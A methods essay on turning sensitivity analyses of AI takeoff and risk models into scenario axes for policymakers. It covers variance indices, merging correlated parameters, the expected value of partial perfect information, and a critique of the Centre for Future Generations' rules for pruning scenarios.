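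Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, asked how much of the total uncertainty comes from the choice of model. They ran six models on the same grid of changes to population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity, with five values of each. They then fitted a simple surrogate to each model's results and drew a million combinations of the three inputs.

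Their measure compares the spread of the models' average results with the total spread. The published table labels the results as shares of variance, but its footnote defines them as ratios of standard deviations, so they must be squared to get shares of variance. After squaring, the choice of model accounts for about 2% of the variance in economic output in 2100, 7% for warming and 14% for emissions. These are first-order indices for the choice of model, with equal weights.

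The exception is the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, where the choice of model accounts for 64% of the variance. Only three of the models estimate it, with medians of $2, $15 and $18. The model with the lowest median uses a different equation for the damage that warming causes.

Gillingham and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about parameters generally matters more than differences between models, and that productivity growth contributes most to the uncertainty in nearly every output. But that ranking is an average over the models, which differ by a factor of two and a half in how strongly warming responds to climate sensitivity. As the one-line example shows, a low index for the choice of model doesn't guarantee that the parameters rank in the same order in every model.

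### Why the climate result may not carry over to AI

Climate modellers have compared their models for decades. Gillingham and colleagues compared six models and found that, with their usual settings, all of them put warming in 2100 between 3.75 and 4.25 °C. They suspect that teams revised their models after earlier comparisons. AI takeoff models are only a few years old, and at least half of a five-year change in one model's forecast came from correcting or extending the model.

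The outputs differ too. Physics and past measurements constrain estimates of warming, but nobody has observed a takeoff or an AI catastrophe. If estimates of takeoff length and catastrophe probability behave like any of the climate results, they probably behave like those for the social cost of carbon. That cost also depends on something poorly known, the equation for consequences.

The climate study also covered only three parameters, which every model could accommodate. The AI models differ in which quantities they include, such as research taste or the computing power for experiments. An uncertain quantity that appears in only one model can't be a common input, so its effect is counted as part of the differences between models.

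A similar comparison for AI would still be feasible. The teams could agree on three observable inputs, such as the share of AI research automated today, how fast that share is rising, and the future growth of computing power. Running every combination of five values for each input would take 125 runs per model. The teams would also have to agree on the outputs, such as the date of 99% automation and the time from then to superintelligence. They would then have to publish each model's ranking separately before averaging anything.

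## From a ranking of parameters to scenario axes

A sensitivity analysis can end with a list of ten or more influential parameters, but a scenario set only has room for two or three axes. Simply taking the top entries is risky, because they may all describe the same uncertainty or have no bearing on what readers have to decide. A scenario writer can get from the list to the axes in five steps:

1. Drop inputs that only shift dates, if the readers' plans don't depend on dates.
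2. Merge inputs that act through the same quantity.
3. Check that the remaining candidates can vary independently.
4. Choose levels for each axis that produce clearly different worlds.
5. Add, by judgement, important uncertainties that the model leaves out.

### When the date matters

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends tying each policy to the evidence most relevant to it. Governments can adjust workforce policy when they see AI displacing workers, and security measures when AI systems show dangerous abilities. They should keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about timelines. None of these plans requires a forecast date, so scenarios written for them can leave out, for example, the growth factor for time-horizon doublings, even though it ranks first among the parameters that affect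 when the automated coder arrives.

Dates do matter for preparations that take a long time. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the investments they recommend would not mature soon enough to be useful. In the one-line model of AI progress, which puts the milestone 2.4 to 12 years away, a two-year programme started now is ready in time in every run, but a six-year programme is ready in only half of them. Someone deciding whether to fund the six-year programme therefore needs a date axis.

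### Merging inputs that act through one quantity

Three parameters lead the ranking for the date of the automated coder in the AI Futures Model: the growth factor, the present doubling time of the horizon, and the horizon that an automated coder needs. In the developer's test described earlier, takeoff lasted four years and two months whichever of the first two was used to delay the automated coder to about 2040. The developer also tried the required horizon, according to the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Even its maximum value could not cause that much delay alone, so the developer also set the growth factor to 0.95 and the doubling time to 6 months. The automated coder then arrived in August 2040, and takeoff lasted four years and three months. All three parameters therefore belong on one axis, which a scenario writer could call "how much AI must improve before it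 can do all the coding". Using the growth factor and the doubling time as separate axes would waste scenarios, because a world with slow doublings that get easier could have nearly the same dates as one with fast doublings that don't.

Two of the leading parameters for takeoff speed also belong on the same axis. The taste slope and the advantage of the best researchers over the median affect the feedback loop in research taste through a single number, *m*, which is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the advantage. A slope of 2.3 with an advantage of 4 gives the same *m* as a slope of 2.44 with an advantage of 3.7, so these two worlds don't differ in whether the loop sustains itself.

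Two parameters should be merged only if they have the same effect on every output the scenario set covers. In the one-line model, either raising the gap *g* from 6 to 8 or lowering hardware growth *h* from 0.5 to 0.25 puts the first milestone eight years away. But the second milestone, two factors of ten further on, follows 2 years later if *g* was raised and 2.7 years later if *h* was lowered. A scenario set about warning time should therefore keep *g* and *h* separate, while one that covers only the date of the first milestone can merge them.

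### Independence and levels

Suppose two inputs follow bell curves, and a scenario writer splits each at its median into "high" and "low". If the inputs are independent, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance. If their correlation is 0.8, "both high" and "both low" have a 40% chance each, and the other two combinations have a 10% chance each.

A 10% chance is not a reason to delete a scenario. Sarma and colleagues want planners to focus on futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for, even if they are unlikely. The correlation may also be wrong, especially if it is partly assumed, like the link between early automation and fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model. Being contradictory is a better reason to remove a combination than being rare in the model's results.

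The levels on each axis should lie on either side of a threshold where the course of events changes. The two ends of a parameter's range, or its median and one end, may both fall on the same side. In the simplified software intelligence explosion, the returns to software research, *r*, have a median of 1.2 and a high end of 3.6. Progress accelerates at both values, so using them as levels would give a fast scenario and a faster one. With *r* at 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency takes 19% longer than the last, and with *r* at 1.6 it takes 23% less time. These two values are closer together but give more distinct scenarios, because progress slows in one and accelerates in the other.

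An axis is also more useful if people can observe which level they are at. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Nobody can observe *r* directly, so a scenario with high returns should describe what people would notice, such as new AI systems arriving at shorter and shorter intervals with no increase in computing power.

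### Inputs or outputs as axes

A model's output, such as takeoff speed, can also be an axis. One reason to use an output is that the outcome affects readers whatever caused it. An output can also combine the effects of many parameters that would each make a weak axis. Output axes are also easier to keep when the model changes, because two takeoff models may share few parameters but both produce a length of takeoff.

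The main drawback of using a model's output as an axis is that futures with the same output can call for different responses. Suppose two takeoffs both last a year. In one, a company's AI keeps improving its own software on the chips it already has. In the other, progress depends on a rapid expansion of data centres. Restricting chip sales might slow the second takeoff but would do little to slow the first. A scenario set with takeoff speed as an axis would put both in the "fast" category and could mislead readers about what they can do.

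Two outputs from one model are also likely to be correlated, because the same inputs drive both. What counts as an output depends on the model. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) treats a sudden takeoff as a cause, because it makes misaligned AI more likely, whereas in takeoff models the length of takeoff is an output.

A good compromise is to use the model's output as the axis and its inputs to write the scenarios. The writer can use Monte Carlo filtering to find which input values the fast-takeoff runs have in common. If these runs fall into two groups with different causes, and the causes require different plans, each group should have its own scenario. Scenario discovery goes further by starting from a policy. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan et al., 2015) describes it as defining scenarios as sets of future states in which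 a proposed policy fails to meet its goals.

### Influence on the decision

An input can have a large effect on a model's output without affecting what anyone should do. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give the example of choosing among three sites for a Swiss nuclear waste store. One criterion is the probability that erosion exposes the waste within a million years. Some factors may change this probability a lot but leave the same site looking best, while others with a smaller effect may change the choice. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) criticises varying inputs one at a time because this doesn't measure an input's ability to change the recommended decision.

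The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) does measure it. The EVPPI of an input is how much better a decision-maker could expect to do by learning the input's true value before choosing. If *f*(*d*, *X*) is the benefit of policy *d* when the inputs are *X*, then

EVPPI(*X*<sub>i</sub>) = E[ max<sub>*d*</sub> E( *f*(*d*, *X*) | *X*<sub>i</sub> ) ] − max<sub>*d*</sub> E( *f*(*d*, *X*) )

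The first term is the expected benefit if the decision-maker learns *X*<sub>i</sub> and then picks the best policy for that value. The second is the expected benefit of the policy that looks best now. If the same policy is best for every value of *X*<sub>i</sub>, the two terms are equal and the information has no value.

In an example based on the one-line model, a ministry wants an inspection agency running before AI reaches the second, dangerous milestone. Setting up the agency takes two years. The ministry can start when AI reaches the first milestone, or start now at an extra cost of $4 billion. If the agency is not running in time, the damage is $10 billion. These figures are illustrative, and *g* still ranges from 3 to 9 and *h* from 0.25 to 0.75.

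The time between the milestones is 2 / (*h* + 0.5) years. It is less than two years if *h* is above 0.5, which is true in half of the runs. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $5 billion, so the ministry should set up the agency now, which costs $4 billion.

If the ministry could learn *h* first, it would wait when *h* is below 0.5, which costs nothing, and act now when it is above. Its expected cost would fall to $2 billion, so learning *h* is worth $2 billion. Learning *g* would never change the decision, because the gap to the first milestone has no effect on the time between the two milestones. Yet *g* accounts for most of the uncertainty about when AI reaches the dangerous milestone.

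| Input | Share of variance in the date of the second milestone | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the first milestone, *g* | 67% | $0 |
| Hardware growth, *h* | 31% | $2 billion |

If a scenario writer used the top-ranked input as the only axis, the ministry would get an early scenario and a late scenario that both require the same plan.

The result depends on the policies available and their costs. Suppose the early agency instead costs $0.65 billion for every year until the first milestone, so that its total cost still averages about $4 billion. If the ministry learned that *g* was above about 7.5, it would do better to wait, because keeping an idle agency for so long would cost too much. Learning *g* is then worth $0.12 billion, still far less than the $2.2 billion for *h*.

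In this example, the analyst could have avoided the problem by choosing the time between the milestones as the output. But sometimes the most valuable input to learn about has no effect on the results of the current plan. Straub and colleagues compare three protection systems that cost €13, €15 and €17 million, where the more expensive systems are stronger on average. The middle one is the best choice, with an expected total cost of €15.84 million including damage. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, €459,000, because the planners might switch to it if it proved strong enough. Learning the strength of the most expensive system is worth nothing, because it would cost more than €15.84 million even if it prevented all damage.

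Variance and value sometimes rank inputs the same way. Straub and colleagues show that an input's first-order index equals its share of the value of perfect information if the decision is to estimate the output and the loss grows with the square of the error. Variance shares therefore suit someone who has to publish a single best forecast. The two rankings also matched when Straub and colleagues changed their example to let planners choose any strength.

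### Estimating the value of information

Strong and Oakley (2013), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, estimate the EVPPI from one set of Monte Carlo runs, with every policy tested on each run:

1. Sort the runs by the input of interest and cut them into slices of equal size.
2. Within each slice, average the benefit of each policy and keep the highest average.
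3. Average these highest values over all the slices.
4. Subtract the average benefit of the policy that is best over all the runs.

If the slices are too small, chance differences between policies inflate the estimate. If they are too large, the input varies too much within each slice and the estimate shrinks towards zero. With a million runs in 1,000 slices, the method estimated the value of one input at £612.63, when the true value was £612.38.

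That test used a hypothetical medical decision between two options, with 19 uncertain inputs. The option that was better on average came out ahead in only 54% of the runs, and learning the values of all the inputs was worth £1,046. But 13 of the 19 were each worth less than a penny to learn. A similar result for an AI model would greatly shorten the list of possible axes.

Before dropping an input, the analyst should test it in combination with others, because two inputs can be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. In the earlier example, a conflict breaks out if exactly one of two countries restricts AI, and each country's choice is a coin toss. Suppose a conflict costs $10 billion and a government can prevent all the damage by spending $4 billion in advance. Learning one country's choice leaves the chance of conflict at 50%, so the government spends the money anyway. Learning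 both choices is worth $2 billion on average, because the government then spends the $4 billion only in the half of cases where a conflict would break out.

Scenario writers usually can't find out the true value of an input, but they can still use the EVPPI to see whether worlds with different values of the input call for different policies, which is what an axis is for. To calculate the EVPPI, the analyst has to list the policies and put a value on their results. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because their aims and constraints differ. A set of scenarios written for many organisations therefore has no single EVPPI ranking. The calculation also covers only the listed policies, so it can't take into account new ones that the scenarios might prompt readers to think of.

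### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its parameters

CFG selected its parameters by judgement. It began with 25 that seemed able to change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or which safety research to prioritise. It then cut these to nine by looking for causal independence. This filter has the same purpose as the merging test, but uses discussion instead of model runs. It removed "upstream" parameters, which matter mainly through their effect on others, and "downstream" ones, which mostly follow from others. For example, a shortage of AI chips was upstream because it matters mainly by delaying automated AI research, and job losses were downstream because they depend on how autonomous AI becomes.

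The table shows how CFG defined the nine and which quantities in the models covered earlier come closest to them.

| Parameter | CFG counts it as true if | Closest quantity in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does common office tasks of more than five steps | Share of tasks automated |
| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research at least three times as fast | Speed-up of research |
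| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI its developer's goals even when people can't judge its work | Carlsmith's alignment premise |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse | Froolow's premise on deliberate misuse |
| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one | None |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others | None |
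| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with over 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | None |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive advantage | None |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree binding limits on advanced AI | None |

Five of the nine, all concerning competition, access or politics, have no counterpart, so no sensitivity analysis of the takeoff models could have ranked them. The first two are outputs of those models, not inputs. CFG's list also omits people's ability to regain control after a serious failure, which leads most rankings of Carlsmith's premises, although one of the final scenarios can end in a loss of control.

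From the 512 possible combinations, CFG removed those that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four rules for doing so:

- It dropped worlds with neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment, because alignment matters less if AI stays weaker.
- It dropped worlds with a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead but no multilateral agreement.
- It kept powerful open-weight models only in worlds where people misuse them.
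- It dropped worlds in which the US–China rivalry escalates without automated AI research.

Together, these rules leave 210 combinations. CFG's staff then grouped these into ten narratives, so most of the narrowing came from this step, which has no comparable rules. For each group, they asked whether changing another parameter would alter what the scenario meant for decisions. If it would not, they did not give the variation its own scenario. This question is close to the one the EVPPI is used to answer, but CFG answered it by discussion.

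Because CFG published its rules, outsiders can find problems in them. The second rule seems to be based on a mistake, since CFG takes a narrow lead to mean at least one year when explaining the rule but defines it as less than one year. Under the definition, the rule removes every future in which a Chinese developer is the clear front-runner and there is no multilateral agreement. Such a future may be unlikely, but it is not contradictory, and a European government might want to prepare for it. The rule on open-weight models contains a similar mistake. As printed, it removes the combination with inadequate guardrails, which CFG wanted to keep, according to its explanation.

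The fourth rule conflicts with the test of causal independence. If rivalry can escalate only after AI research is automated, then rivalry partly depends on automation. CFG could have kept automation as an axis and used rivalry to divide the scenarios in which automation happens.

Using judgement also let CFG respond to arguments that no model included. CFG first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rival powers might settle into a long standoff instead, so the published arms race scenario has two endings. The two axes of CFG's final chart, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, are both outcomes. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced AI* that these dimensions "are not precisely defined". The chart is therefore a guide for readers and played no part in generating the scenarios.

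### Combining models and judgement

No published set of AI scenarios seems to have taken its axes from a formal sensitivity analysis. CFG and the Government Office for Science both used morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of several parameters and removes inconsistent combinations. The AI Futures Model's website comes closest, with the five most influential parameters as its main sliders, but readers have to make their own scenarios with them.

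*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, recommends generating tens of thousands of futures by computer and finding the clusters in which a policy fails. Its author was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance. Energy researchers already use rankings in a similar way. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) varies inputs one at a time, ranks them by how much variation they cause across all the outputs, and uses the ranking to guide the rest of the analysis. As a rough check for interactions between inputs, it repeats the ranking with the other inputs fixed at different values.

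A writer of AI scenarios could take some axes from models and others from judgement. Suppose a government department wants to prepare for serious failures of advanced AI. One axis, drawn from the takeoff models, could be whether AI progress accelerates by itself once AI does all the research. Another, drawn from the risk models, could be whether people can regain control after a serious failure. The department might use its own judgement to add whether the US and China cooperate, which none of the models includes.

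The first two axes are not independent, because a faster takeoff leaves less time to regain control. The writer could reduce the overlap by redefining the second axis as whether developers and governments have a tested way to shut down widely used AI systems within days. People can observe this before a failure, and the department can influence it. The three axes give eight combinations, and the department can merge any that call for the same preparations.
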